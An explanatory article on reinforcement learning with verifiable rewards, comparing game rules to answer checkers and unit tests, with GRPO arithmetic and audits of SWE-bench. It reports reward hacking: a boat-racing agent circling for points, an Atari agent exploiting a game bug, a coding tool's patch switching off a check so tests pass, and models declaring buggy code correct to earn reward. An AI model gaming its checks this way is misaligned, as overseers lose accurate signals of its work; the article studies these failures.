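# Game Rules and Answer Checkers as Rewards in Reinforcement Learning

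## How is passing a check like winning a game?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program improves by trial and error. The program, called the *policy*, is a rule for choosing what to do next. Each attempt at a task earns a number, called the *reward*, and a training procedure adjusts the policy to make behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. The method's most famous successes have been in board games, where the reward is the result of the game.

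Developers now train language models, the systems behind chatbots, in much the same way. The policy writes text instead of placing stones, and on mathematics and programming problems a small program, the *checker* (usually called a verifier in papers), determines whether the finished attempt earns reward. This is usually called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, lists it among the methods that developers often use to fine-tune language models.

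### A game of Go and a sum of primes

AlphaZero, a system from the AI company DeepMind, is the clearest example from games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) but no human games to copy. For any Go position, its neural network outputs a probability for each of 362 moves (the board's 361 points plus a pass) and an estimate of the final result. The system plays both sides, and before each move it uses these outputs to guide a search through 800 simulated continuations.

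When the game ends, the rules give the final position a score of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. If a Go game ran past a length limit, the system stopped it and scored the board as it stood under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a version of Go's rules precise enough for a program to apply. Training then moves the network's predicted result, v, towards the actual result, z, and its move probabilities, p, towards those produced by the search, π. It does this by minimising (z − v)² − πᵀ log p, plus a term that keeps the network's weights small.

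In this scheme, called *outcome reward*, the finished attempt gets one reward and the individual steps get none. A clever capture and a blunder forty moves later are both rewarded according to the game's final result.

Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example for language models. A model is asked, "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" It lists the eight primes, adds them one at a time and ends with 77 inside a box, a convention from mathematical typesetting that makes the answer easy for a program to find. The checker extracts the contents of the box and compares them with the *reference answer*, a stored 77. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The list of primes and the running total don't affect the reward.

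The two cases line up part by part:

| | A game of Go | A written solution |
|---|---|---|
| One choice | a stone on a free point, or a pass | the next token (a word or piece of a word) |
| A finished attempt | a game at its last position | a solution with its final answer |
| What decides | the rules | the checker and its reference answer |
| Success | a win, +1 | a match, 1 |
| Failure | a loss, −1 | no match, 0 |

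Programming problems fit the right-hand column, except that they seldom have a single correct text to store. The checker instead uses *unit tests*, which run the model's program on known inputs and check the outputs. In Lambert's example, the model must write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, and the tests check that it returns 0 for n = 0, 1 for n = 1 and 55 for n = 10. Usually the reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 if it fails any.

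In both columns, a long series of choices ends in one number, and no person has to look at the attempt to produce it. This makes it practical to repeat the process many times. AlphaZero played 21 million games of Go in 34 hours of training. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a language model named DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions in each step and 16 attempts at each question, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. A person marking one attempt every minute, without sleep, would need about ten years to mark them all.

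Automatic scoring still requires human work, but people do it in advance. Somebody settled the rules of Go once, and the same rules score every game. A maths checker can also reuse its procedure of finding the boxed answer and comparing it with a reference answer, but somebody has to prepare that reference answer for each problem. Each programming problem likewise needs its own tests.

Games and answer checking also differ in ways unrelated to the judge. AlphaZero plays against itself, so its opponent gets stronger as the policy does, whereas a question about primes stays equally hard throughout training. AlphaZero also began from random play, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero began from a model that had already learned from a huge body of text. It more or less had to, because random words would almost never end in a correct answer inside a box, and the policy would have no successes to learn from.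 The learning procedures differ too, but the source of the reward is the part that carries over from games.

### One update by hand

The training procedure still needs a way to turn a pass or a fail into a change in the policy. One widely used method is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. A pass on a problem that the policy always solves provides little new information, so GRPO compares each reward with the reward expected for that policy on that problem. The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. GRPO does without the second network by having the policy attempt the same problem several times and using the group's average reward as the expected reward.

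Suppose the policy attempts one problem eight times and the checker accepts two. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s.

1. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25.
2. Two attempts lie 0.75 above the mean and six lie 0.25 below it. The average squared distance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625)/8 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433.
3. Each attempt's *advantage* is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. An accepted attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ 1.73. A rejected one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58.

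The procedure assigns each attempt's advantage to every token in that attempt. It then changes the policy to make the tokens of the two accepted solutions more likely in their contexts and those of the six rejected ones less likely. The size of the advantage determines how strongly it does so. A mistake that an accepted solution later corrects therefore gets the same advantage, 1.73, as the step that corrects it. To restrain these changes, the procedure removes the incentive to move a token's probability beyond a set range in a single round of updates, and penalises the policy for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

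The pushes balance, since two lots of 1.73 equal six lots of 0.58. More generally, if a share s of the group passes, an accepted attempt has an advantage of √((1 − s)/s) and a rejected one has −√(s/(1 − s)). With one pass in eight, the lone success gets 2.65. With seven passes in eight, each success gets only 0.38 and the lone failure gets −2.65. Lambert points out this side effect in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages larger on questions where nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. If all eight pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the problem. (The standard deviation is then zero. The version of the formula in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes a tiny constant to stabilise the division.)

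Shao and colleagues first ran GRPO on scores from a learned model of answer quality, and the arithmetic is the same when a checker supplies ones and zeros. It is also the same when the checker is wrong, because GRPO's only information about which of the eight solutions are correct is their scores.

### Wrong passes and wrong failures

A checker can make two kinds of error. One is a *false positive*, which is a wrong attempt that the checker accepts. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a task in which the model reads a Python function and declares it either buggy, with a counterexample, or correct. The checker can confirm a counterexample, but it can only check a verdict of "correct" by running the tests it has. A model that calls a buggy function correct therefore gets the reward if those tests miss the bug.

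A *false negative* is a correct attempt that the checker rejects. In *Tulu 3*, Lambert and colleagues (2024) trained a model partly on school-level word problems, and their checker took the final number in the response as the model's answer. If a solution to the sum-of-primes problem ended with "The sum is 77, from 8 primes", that checker would take 8 as the answer and give the attempt no reward.

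The damage a checker's errors do depends on how often they occur and whether the policy can learn to trigger them. Such errors hardly arise in AlphaZero's games. A final position in Go is a win because the rules count it as one, so there is no separate fact against which the result could be wrong.

### Where the comparison came from

The best-known statement of the contrast is *RLHF is just barely RL*, an August 2024 post by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In it, he complained about how developers were training chatbots. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, was then the last major stage in building a chatbot. Human raters compare pairs of responses, a second network (the *reward model*) learns to predict which response they will prefer, and the policy then trains to score well with that network.

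Karpathy imagined training AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, the same way. Raters would compare pairs of board positions and pick the one they liked better. After perhaps 100,000 comparisons, a reward model would imitate their "vibe check", and the program would learn to reach positions that people like. He thought this would fail, partly because a position that people like may not be a winning one. He considered a second problem much worse. A reward model is a huge network trained on only some positions, so a policy that trains hard against it will find strange ones that score highly by accident. He reported the same problem in chatbots. After too much training, they may answer many prompts with something like "The the the the the the" because the reward model happens to score it highly, so developers have to stop after a few hundred or a few thousand steps. Training on actual Go results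 can continue because that reward is easy to compute and, in his words, "impossible to game".

Karpathy still thought RLHF was useful on balance, because a rater who could not write a good poem can usually pick the best of several, and training can exploit that gap. He did not think language models already had a reward like the one in Go. He wrote that nobody had convincingly shown production-grade training of that kind in an open domain and at scale, and he asked what an objective reward would be for summarising an article, telling a joke or rewriting Java code in Python. Tests can at least partly check rewritten code, though, and programming became one of the main subjects of the new training.

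*Tulu 3* introduced the name RLVR three months later. Lambert and colleagues replaced the reward model in the RLHF set-up with a function that returned a fixed reward (they chose 10) for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They trained with PPO on roughly 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics and half instructions with constraints that a program can test. The gains were small. Their model with 8 billion parameters improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on the school-level word problems and from 42.0% to 43.7% on competition problems. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5% on the word problems, where it had little room to improve. Adding the reward model's score to the checker's reward made results on the word problems worse.

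Lambert later recalled that the working name had been "RL with Ground Truth rewards". The name suited mathematics, where a response can be checked against one stored answer, but was a poorer fit for programs and constrained instructions, where many responses can be correct and a checking function can accept any of them. He does not present the idea as new. Rewarding a system for being right is close to the textbook definition of reinforcement learning, and research groups had used correct answers to train language models' reasoning since 2022.

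The major demonstration of rule-based rewards came in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero on the sum of two such rewards, weighted equally. The accuracy reward depended on whether the boxed answer to a mathematics problem was correct, or whether a competition program passed a fixed set of test cases. The format reward was for putting the reasoning between designated tags. It made the total reward slightly more than a win or loss, but it concerned only layout. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

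The company avoided learned reward models on these tasks for a reason close to Karpathy's. It had observed that in large-scale training they are prone to *reward hacking*, in which the policy earns reward by exploiting the scorer instead of doing the task. It also wanted to avoid retraining them. *DeepSeek-R1* did use reward models for general helpfulness, where no rule was available, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because the developers found that longer exposure could lead to hacking. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had trained with rule-based rewards alone for 10,400 steps. These were different runs on different tasks, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it fits Karpathy's claim that a reward that resists exploitation can support much longer training.

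In 2025, David Silver, first author of the AlphaZero paper, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, argued more broadly in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that rewards should come from the consequences of actions. They objected to what they called human prejudgement, in which an expert marks an action as good before anyone has seen its consequences, because the system then cannot discover strategies that the expert fails to appreciate. Rewards could instead come from a user's resting heart rate for a health assistant, or exam results for a tutor. People can supply such rewards too, for example by reporting that a cake was good after eating it rather than approving the recipe beforehand.

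Silver and Sutton acknowledge that game-playing systems never moved from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many vague ones. They see early signs of that move in DeepSeek's work and in DeepMind's AlphaProof. AlphaProof started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks formal proofs.

A reference answer only partly fits their scheme. Nobody judges the steps of the solution in advance, so the policy can find a method that no rater would have favoured. But the stored 77 is a judgement that somebody made in advance, and the same essay warns that a system that learns to match experts' answers may inherit the experts' mistakes. Running a program is closer to observing a consequence, although somebody still chose which inputs to try.

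By the end of 2025, Karpathy seemed to think that language models had the kind of reward he had found missing. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy (2025) described RLVR as the new major stage in training these models. He called its reward functions objective and "non-gameable", and said this was why developers could train against them for so much longer. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) starts from games instead, and calls the rules of Go a "perfect verifier". Taken literally, the two descriptions imply that a checker is to a reasoning task what the rules are to a game. That would be true only if passing a check guaranteed a correct solution as firmly as the rules of Go guarantee that the winner has won.

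## What makes game rules an exact judge?

Game rules are an exact judge because they define what counts as a win. Under *Article 5* of the international chess federation (FIDE)'s laws, a player who checkmates the opponent's king with a legal move wins, and the game ends immediately. Nobody can later discover that the checkmate was not a win, because the article defines it as one.

An answer checker, unlike the rules of a game, can be wrong about the correct result. Article 5 also makes stalemate, in which the player to move has no legal move but is not in check, a draw. If FIDE voted to make stalemate a loss, it would be a loss from then on. But if somebody changed the stored answer to the sum-of-primes problem from 77 to 75, perhaps because they forgot that 2 is prime, the checker would reward 75 even though the primes below 20 still add up to 77.

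The rules of chess define success, whereas a stored answer to a math problem is evidence of the correct answer, which arithmetic defines. This evidence is usually very good because somebody has worked the problem out. Unit tests tend to be weaker evidence that code is correct because they cover only some inputs. The three Fibonacci tests described earlier would accept a function that returned 0 for n = 0, 1 for n = 1 and 55 for everything else.

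### What a win leaves out

Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The margin of victory doesn't affect the reward, even in Go, where the rules produce one. Suppose that White receives 6.5 extra points for moving second, and that each of the board's 361 points ends up belonging to one of the players. If Black has 184 points and White has 177, Black wins by half a point and receives +1. If Black has 300 and White has 61, Black wins by 232.5 points and still receives +1.

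Chess has no official margin of victory, but players often count the pieces each side has left. *Diversifying AI* (2023), a study of chess programs based on AlphaZero, includes a position in which White has three queens and two rooks against several bishops and one pawn. White cannot break through, so the correct result is a draw and both sides would get a reward of 0.

Style and quality of play don't affect the reward either. An elegant attack earns the same +1 as a dull game in which the opponent blundered at the end. These omissions are harmless if the goal is a program that wins, but a win is only rough evidence that a program plays attractive chess or teaches well, much as a passed test is only rough evidence that code is correct.

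### Wei's five conditions

Definitions aren't the only reason why games suit this kind of training. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, argued that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. He listed five conditions that make a task easy to verify, and they apply to Go, answer keys and test suites as follows:

| Wei's condition | Final position in Go | Maths answer key | Test suite |
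|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes, once the players have chosen a version of the rules | Yes, if the problem has one definite answer | Mostly, though the task may leave unusual cases open |
| A check takes seconds | Yes | Yes | Usually, unless the program is slow |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The verdict closely tracks quality (low noise) | Exactly, if quality means winning | Closely, unless the key is wrong or the checker misreads the answer | Only as far as the tests cover the program's behaviour |
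| The verdict ranks solutions by quality | No, only win or loss | No, only match or no match | No, if one failed test means no reward |

Answer keys and test suites allow fast checking largely because of the advance work described earlier. Wei gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers, which is normally as hard to check as to do, but trivial to check with the answer in hand. Wei similarly says that tests allow a quick check of a program if they have "ample coverage". The fourth condition depends on that coverage.

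According to Wei, Go and most AI benchmarks don't meet the fifth condition because their solutions are either right or wrong. He contrasts them with the problem of finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven hexagons of a fixed size. Any valid arrangement has a measurable size, so a program can detect even a slight improvement.

His remedy for yes-or-no rewards is to average them over many examples. In 100 games of Go against AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program, AlphaZero won 60 and lost 40, for an average reward of +0.2. That average is a graded measure of the player, but it doesn't show which win was played best. AlphaZero evidently learned without grades for individual wins, helped by its value estimates and search. It overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training.

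### When the score stands in for the goal

Many games award points instead of a single win or loss, and the points may not measure what the developers care about. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an example in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They were training a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a program with a high score would also race well.

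The program instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that it hit them just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but the program still scored 20 percent more on average than human players.

The game counted the points correctly, but it was a mistake to use them as a measure of racing. DeepMind (2020) later described the targets as a *shaping reward*, extra reward given along the way to make a distant goal easier to learn. Such rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are *potential-based*. In the simplest potential-based scheme, each situation has a fixed value, and the program earns the difference in value when it moves from one to another. A loop back to the starting situation then earns nothing overall, so the program would have had no reason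 to circle in the lagoon.

A score that usually agrees with the goal may not be good enough. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls a stand-in reward *unhackable* if switching to a policy that earns more of it can never lower the true reward. Among all policies that may choose their actions at random, a stand-in that differs from the true reward can be unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant, so close agreement provides no guarantee. Training will not always find a harmful policy, and useful unhackable pairs of rewards always exist if the set of possible policies is finite. Training a chess program to win avoids the problem because the reward and the goal are the same.

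### When the program is the rulebook

Computer games raise a further difficulty because the program that runs the game also keeps the score. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained networks to play Atari games with a simple form of artificial evolution. In each round, they made 798 randomly altered copies of a network, had each copy play the game, and combined the 50 best into the network for the next round.

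One of the resulting networks found a bug in Q*bert, a game in which a character hops between platforms. It completed the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the second level. Instead, the platforms began to blink and the score rose to nearly a million points within the time limit, for reasons the researchers could not explain. The trick was unreliable, and the network scored low in 22 of 30 test games. It still averaged about 263,000 points, compared with 12,775 for the best run of the rival algorithm they tested.

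Another solution exploited the game's design rather than a bug. The character waited until an enemy was next to it, then jumped off the edge. The enemy followed and died, which earned enough points to replace the life the character had lost. The network kept repeating this instead of completing the level.

Calling the million points a bug assumes some standard outside the program, presumably what the designers intended. If the program itself is the rulebook, its score cannot be wrong. Chess has written laws that a program can be checked against, and programs sometimes apply them incorrectly. Under those laws, a player who runs out of time loses, unless no series of legal moves would let the opponent deliver checkmate, in which case the game is a draw. Ambrona (2022) explained in *A Practical Algorithm for Chess Unwinnability* that the chess community had considered this condition too hard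 to compute. Chess websites therefore did not apply it rigorously and gave some games the wrong result.

Ambrona wrote a program to decide the question. In a forum post, *dead draw detector*, he reported running it on 5 million games from the website Lichess that one player had won on time. It found 319 false positives, or about one in 15,700, in which the website awarded a win but the game was a draw under the laws of chess. Such errors are very rare, but timeouts are common. In a sample of about 712,000 Lichess games from March 2014, *UniMaia* (2026) counted 33% that ended on time and 27% that ended in checkmate. (Most of the rest ended in resignation.) The written rule is precise enough for a program to remove the error completely. According to its documentation, the current version of the tool, CHA-Solver's *chasolver 3.0.0*, has resolved every timeout in a database of more than 7 billion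 games.

Programmers also change the rules. Silver and colleagues stopped chess games that went on too long and called them draws, and they made a draw automatic once a position had occurred three times. *ChessArena* (2025), a system for testing language models at chess, calls a draw after five repetitions or 200 moves, and gives the opponent the win if a model still hasn't produced a legal move after five retries. Strictly speaking, these are slightly different games, and each program can judge its own version exactly.

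The official laws of chess are less complete than any of these programs. FIDE (2022) acknowledges in the preface that the laws cannot cover every situation, and directs people to reason from similar cases when no article applies. AlphaZero needed only the laws that a computer can apply without such judgement.

### Two attacks on KataGo

In Go, the choice of rules can determine who wins. Near the end of a game, some stones are usually *dead*, meaning they are still on the board but their owner could not save them from capture. Human players normally agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting. If they disagree, they play on or ask a referee.

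The Tromp-Taylor rules, which AlphaZero used, don't require this agreement. Stones stay on the board unless a player captures them. Each player scores one point for every stone and one for every empty point in a region that touches only that player's colour. A single uncaptured enemy stone can therefore stop a large empty area from scoring, even if the stone could not have escaped capture. These rules suit computers, but the British Go Association's *Comparison of Some Go Rules* notes that they are not widely used.

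The difference mattered in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), which trained a program purely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In the *passing attack*, the program secured one corner and left scattered stones in the area that KataGo controlled. A human player in KataGo's position might well have considered the game won and passed. KataGo also passed, and the attacker then passed too, which ended the game. The attacker's corner counted, but the empty points in KataGo's area did not, because the attacker's stones were still among them. The attacker won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that chose moves without searching ahead.

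KataGo lost under rules that it had trained on and was set to use, so the scoring was correct and its decision to pass was a mistake. Wang and colleagues rejected the explanation that it lost on a technicality because it was playing by human conventions. They had switched off the features that make KataGo pass in a more human way. It had trained under many combinations of rules, the version used in these games was at least as common in training as any other, and its network received the current rules as input. That version removed some enemy stones automatically, but only where the surrounding group would survive if its owner passed at every turn, and KataGo passed before its groups were that secure. But a referee who followed the human convention would have given KataGo the win for the same board.

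The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and with this defence the passing attack lost all 1,000 games. They trained a new attacker against the defended program, and it found a weakness unrelated to scoring. In this *cyclic attack*, the attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo without the defence, even when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which the researchers estimate it is much stronger than the best human players. KataGo typically predicted a win with over 99% confidence until shortly before it lost the stones, often just one move before.

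Removing dead stones before the count would reverse many results of the passing attack, but not those of the cyclic attack, which captures a ring of KataGo's stones by exploiting a fault in how it plays. Only the passing attack raises a question about the judge, which is whether the scoring rules match the game the players meant to play.

KataGo's *Supported Go Rules* includes a version of the Japanese rules that programs can use without a referee. It adds two clean-up phases in which the players settle disputes about dead stones by making ordinary moves. A few rare positions get a different score than they would under the actual Japanese rules. Go players can accept this because a slightly different version of Go is still a good game, but developers of maths checkers can't change the rules of addition for convenience, because the checker would then mark some sums wrongly.

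### What an exact result shows

Even when the rules identify the winner correctly, a win may be weak evidence of the winner's skill. Both programs that beat KataGo had learned to exploit that one opponent, but they played poorly otherwise and lost to human amateurs. Similarly, each win in AlphaZero's training games showed only that one copy of the player had done better than another.

In card games, luck also affects the result. Suppose that a poker player bets against one opponent for equal stakes with a hand that has a one-in-five chance of winning. If the player wins, the rules correctly award the money, but a training procedure that used only that hand would reinforce a bad decision. Over many hands, the average result is 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6, a loss of 0.6 of the stake per hand, which shows that the bet was a mistake. Playing more games does not fix the problem of a narrow opponent,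 however. The cyclic attacker could play KataGo a thousand times and still seem to be a much stronger player than it is.

The parallel with language models requires that the event that earns the reward be the outcome the developers want, even if a win doesn't prove skill. Chess meets this requirement for anyone who wants a program that wins at chess, provided that the scoring program applies the intended rules. CoastRunners did not meet it for researchers who wanted a program that could race, however accurately the game counted points.

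A test suite can be an exact judge for one purpose but not for another. If a programming contest defines an accepted solution as one that passes the judges' tests, then passing is success, just as checkmate is. A developer who trains a model on the same tests usually wants programs that also work on untested inputs, for which a pass is only evidence. With ordinary answer keys and unit tests, an attempt can earn the full reward and still be wrong. Formal proof comes closer to chess, because a *proof kernel*, a small program that checks such proofs, accepts one only if every step follows from fixed rules.

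## How do wrong programs pass unit tests?

Each unit test checks a program on a single input, so the three Fibonacci tests described earlier can't rule out a function that is wrong for every other n. Adding more tests leaves the same problem, because a program can look up each tested input in a table, return the expected result, and return nonsense for every other input. Testing every possible input would rule out such programs, but there are usually far too many. A function that takes two 64-bit whole numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, so a computer that tested a billion per second would need about 10²² years.

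*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three nested sets of behaviour. The smallest is what the tests check, the next is everything the task requires, and the largest is everything the reference solution does, including incidental choices that the task leaves to the programmer. A passing program is only guaranteed to meet the task's requirements on the smallest set, so any errors are in behaviour that the task requires but the tests don't check.

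One example is a task that adds stepped slices to a small programming language. In the new notation, a[::-1] = b should write the items of list b into list a in reverse order. One program copied the items one at a time, which works when a and b are different lists. But if a is [1, 2, 3], the instruction a[::-1] = a should produce [3, 2, 1]. The program first writes 1 over the 3 in the last place, later reads that 1 as if it were the original item, and ends with [1, 2, 1]. It passed because the official tests only copied from a separate list.

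### The chance that a fault goes unnoticed

Suppose that a program is wrong on 1% of inputs and that a tester draws inputs at random. Each test has a 99% chance of missing the fault, so the chance that 20 tests all miss it is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. More generally, a program that is wrong on a share e of inputs passes k random tests with probability (1 − e)ᵏ:

| Share of inputs on which the program is wrong | Chance of passing 20 tests | Chance of passing 300 tests |
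|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | practically 0 |
| 1% | 82% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 74% |

If a program is wrong on a fraction e of inputs, about 3/e randomly chosen tests reduce its chance of passing them all to 5%. That is 300 tests for a program that is wrong on 1% of inputs and 3,000 for one that is wrong on 0.1%.

How reliable a pass is also depends on how many of the candidate programs are correct. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 programs, of which 300 are correct and 700 are each wrong on 1% of inputs. All 300 correct programs pass 20 random tests, and so do about 573 of the wrong ones. About two thirds of the programs that pass are therefore wrong (573 out of 873), and if the reward is for passing every test, they earn the same reward as the correct ones. With 300 tests, only about 34 wrong programs pass, or about 10% of all passes.

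Passing the tests is weaker evidence that a program is correct when the problem is harder. If only 50 of the 1,000 programs are correct, about 777 of the 950 wrong ones pass 20 tests, so 94% of the programs that pass are wrong.

### Why the choice of tests matters

People choose the inputs for real tests, so these tests can be much better or much worse than tests with randomly drawn inputs. A function that fails only on an empty list is wrong on a tiny share of all possible lists, but an experienced tester will probably try the empty list first. On the other hand, twenty tests that all use short, sorted lists may find little more than one such test would.

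*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gave an early measurement of both effects on HumanEval, then one of the most widely used sets of programming problems for language models. HumanEval has 164 short Python tasks, with an average of 9.6 tests each. The paper's system, EvalPlus, prompted ChatGPT for about 30 difficult inputs per task and then altered these mechanically to produce many more, for an average of 764 tests per task. It took the expected results from a reference solution.

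The share of tasks that GPT-4 passed fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT's share fell from 73.2% to 63.4%. One of ChatGPT's wrong programs was supposed to return the items that two lists have in common, in sorted order and without repeats. It sorted the items and then converted them to a set, a Python data type that doesn't keep its items in order. The program passed all the original tests but failed a new one with the list [6, 8, 1].

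Most of the 764 tests were unnecessary. Liu and colleagues also built a reduced suite of about 16 tests per task, including the original ones. They chose the additional tests to run every branch of the reference solution, to catch bugs they had planted in it, and to catch wrong programs written by other models. GPT-4 passed 78.0% of tasks with this suite, so about six or seven well-chosen additions caught nearly as many wrong programs as hundreds of generated tests. When they chose additions only to run every branch, GPT-4 still passed 86.0%.

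The wrong programs from other models were the most useful guide, which suggests that different models tend to make the same mistakes. Yao and colleagues likewise note that many attempts at one task often miss the same unusual case. If the tests miss it too, all of those attempts can pass with the same fault.

More tests help only if their expected results are right. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions. One solution, meant to recognise valid dates, rejected 31 December 1999 because it was missing a pair of brackets. The original tests had not revealed this error. The researchers rewrote and tested the reference solutions before using them to generate new expected results.

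### Tests from a merged fix

Many newer programming tasks involve changing a large existing project instead of writing one short function. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) builds such tasks from the records of GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A user can report a bug or request a feature in an *issue*. A developer can then propose a change in a *pull request*, which often contains new tests as well as new code. If the maintainers approve, they merge it into the project.

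The construction has three steps:

1. Collect about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects.
2. Keep those that the maintainers merged, that resolve an issue and that change the project's test files.
3. Run the tests from the pull request before and after adding its other code, and keep the task if at least one test goes from failing to passing.

This left 2,294 tasks. The model receives the issue and the old code, but not the tests, and writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. The patch succeeds if it passes the tests that the old code failed and the developer's own patch (the *reference patch*) passed, along with tests that check that existing functions still work.

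The method supplies realistic tests without anyone having to write them, but often very few of them check the new behaviour. In 60% of the tasks, only one test goes from failing to passing. The median task has another 51 tests that check existing functions, but a patch can pass all of those without fixing the bug.

The developer who wrote the tests knew what the fix looked like and needed to check that particular fix, so they had no reason to anticipate every wrong patch that somebody else might write. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) gives an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. In one mode, SymPy refused to create an ordinary point because it wrongly concluded that the coordinates were imaginary numbers. The reference patch corrected the check for imaginary numbers. An AI tool's patch instead turned the check off in that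 mode, so SymPy would also accept points whose coordinates really were imaginary. This patch passed because none of the tests tried such a point.

The study covered patches by three AI tools for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software engineers had screened for OpenAI in 2024. The official checker runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so that a patch doesn't fail because of irrelevant tests. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the patches that had passed the official checker failed. They also had a language model write tests to find differences between each patch and the reference patch, and 29.6% of passing patches behaved differently. They inspected 77 of these and judged 28.6% to be certainly wrong. They estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong.

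Tests from a merged fix can also reject correct patches by depending on details missing from the issue. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task is to make a diagram-drawing feature read type hints, which are notes in the code about the kind of data a variable holds. The developer's fix added a function named get_annotation, which the tests import by name. A patch that makes the feature work with a differently named function fails before the tests check its behaviour.

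In another task, the original pull request fixed three separate issues with one mathematical function, but the task description covers only one. Models often fixed that issue correctly but failed tests for the other two. The same set of tests can reject correct programs and accept wrong ones, since a test that requires a specific function name may check very little of what the function does.

### OpenAI's two audits

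OpenAI published that analysis of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. It chose the 138 of the 500 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 attempts, so the sample was not random. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 problems, or 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests enforced particular details of the code, as in the Pylint task. In 18.8%, the tests checked functions that the description had not asked for. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

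The 59.4% figure therefore applies only to the sampled problems, not to SWE-bench Verified as a whole. If none of the other 362 problems were flawed, the share for the whole benchmark would be 16.4%. Selecting problems that a model often fails helps find tests that reject correct patches, but it tends to miss tests that accept wrong ones, because a model would usually pass those problems and they would not enter the sample.

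Tests that reject most correct patches can still accept one from a model that has memorized the original fix. OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the reviewers considered almost impossible. One task required a new parameter named edit_only that the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the possibility that a later version of the software had added a parameter with that name.

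OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation. An automated filter had examined all 731 public tasks, along with models' attempts at them, and flagged 286. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of the flagged tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the full set. A separate review of the flagged tasks, with five software engineers per task, put the count at 249, or 34.1%. From these results, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken.

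This audit also looked for tests that accept incomplete work. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Nobody gave the other 445 tasks the same detailed review, so the audit could have missed flawed tasks that the filter failed to flag.

Developers use SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro to evaluate models, not to train them. Training tasks built from merged fixes could easily have the same kinds of flaws, but these audits don't measure how often they do.

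The creators of SWE-Bench Pro released a repaired version in October 2026. In it, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, set a strict standard: a task is valid only if every solution that follows the instructions passes and every other solution fails. They repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, with these main defects:

| Defect | Tasks repaired or removed | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
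| Fault in the grading program or its environment | 247 | Correct patches fail |
| Tests require something that the instructions don't state | 141 | Correct patches fail |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Correct patches fail |
| Tests miss part of the change | 34 | Incomplete patches pass |
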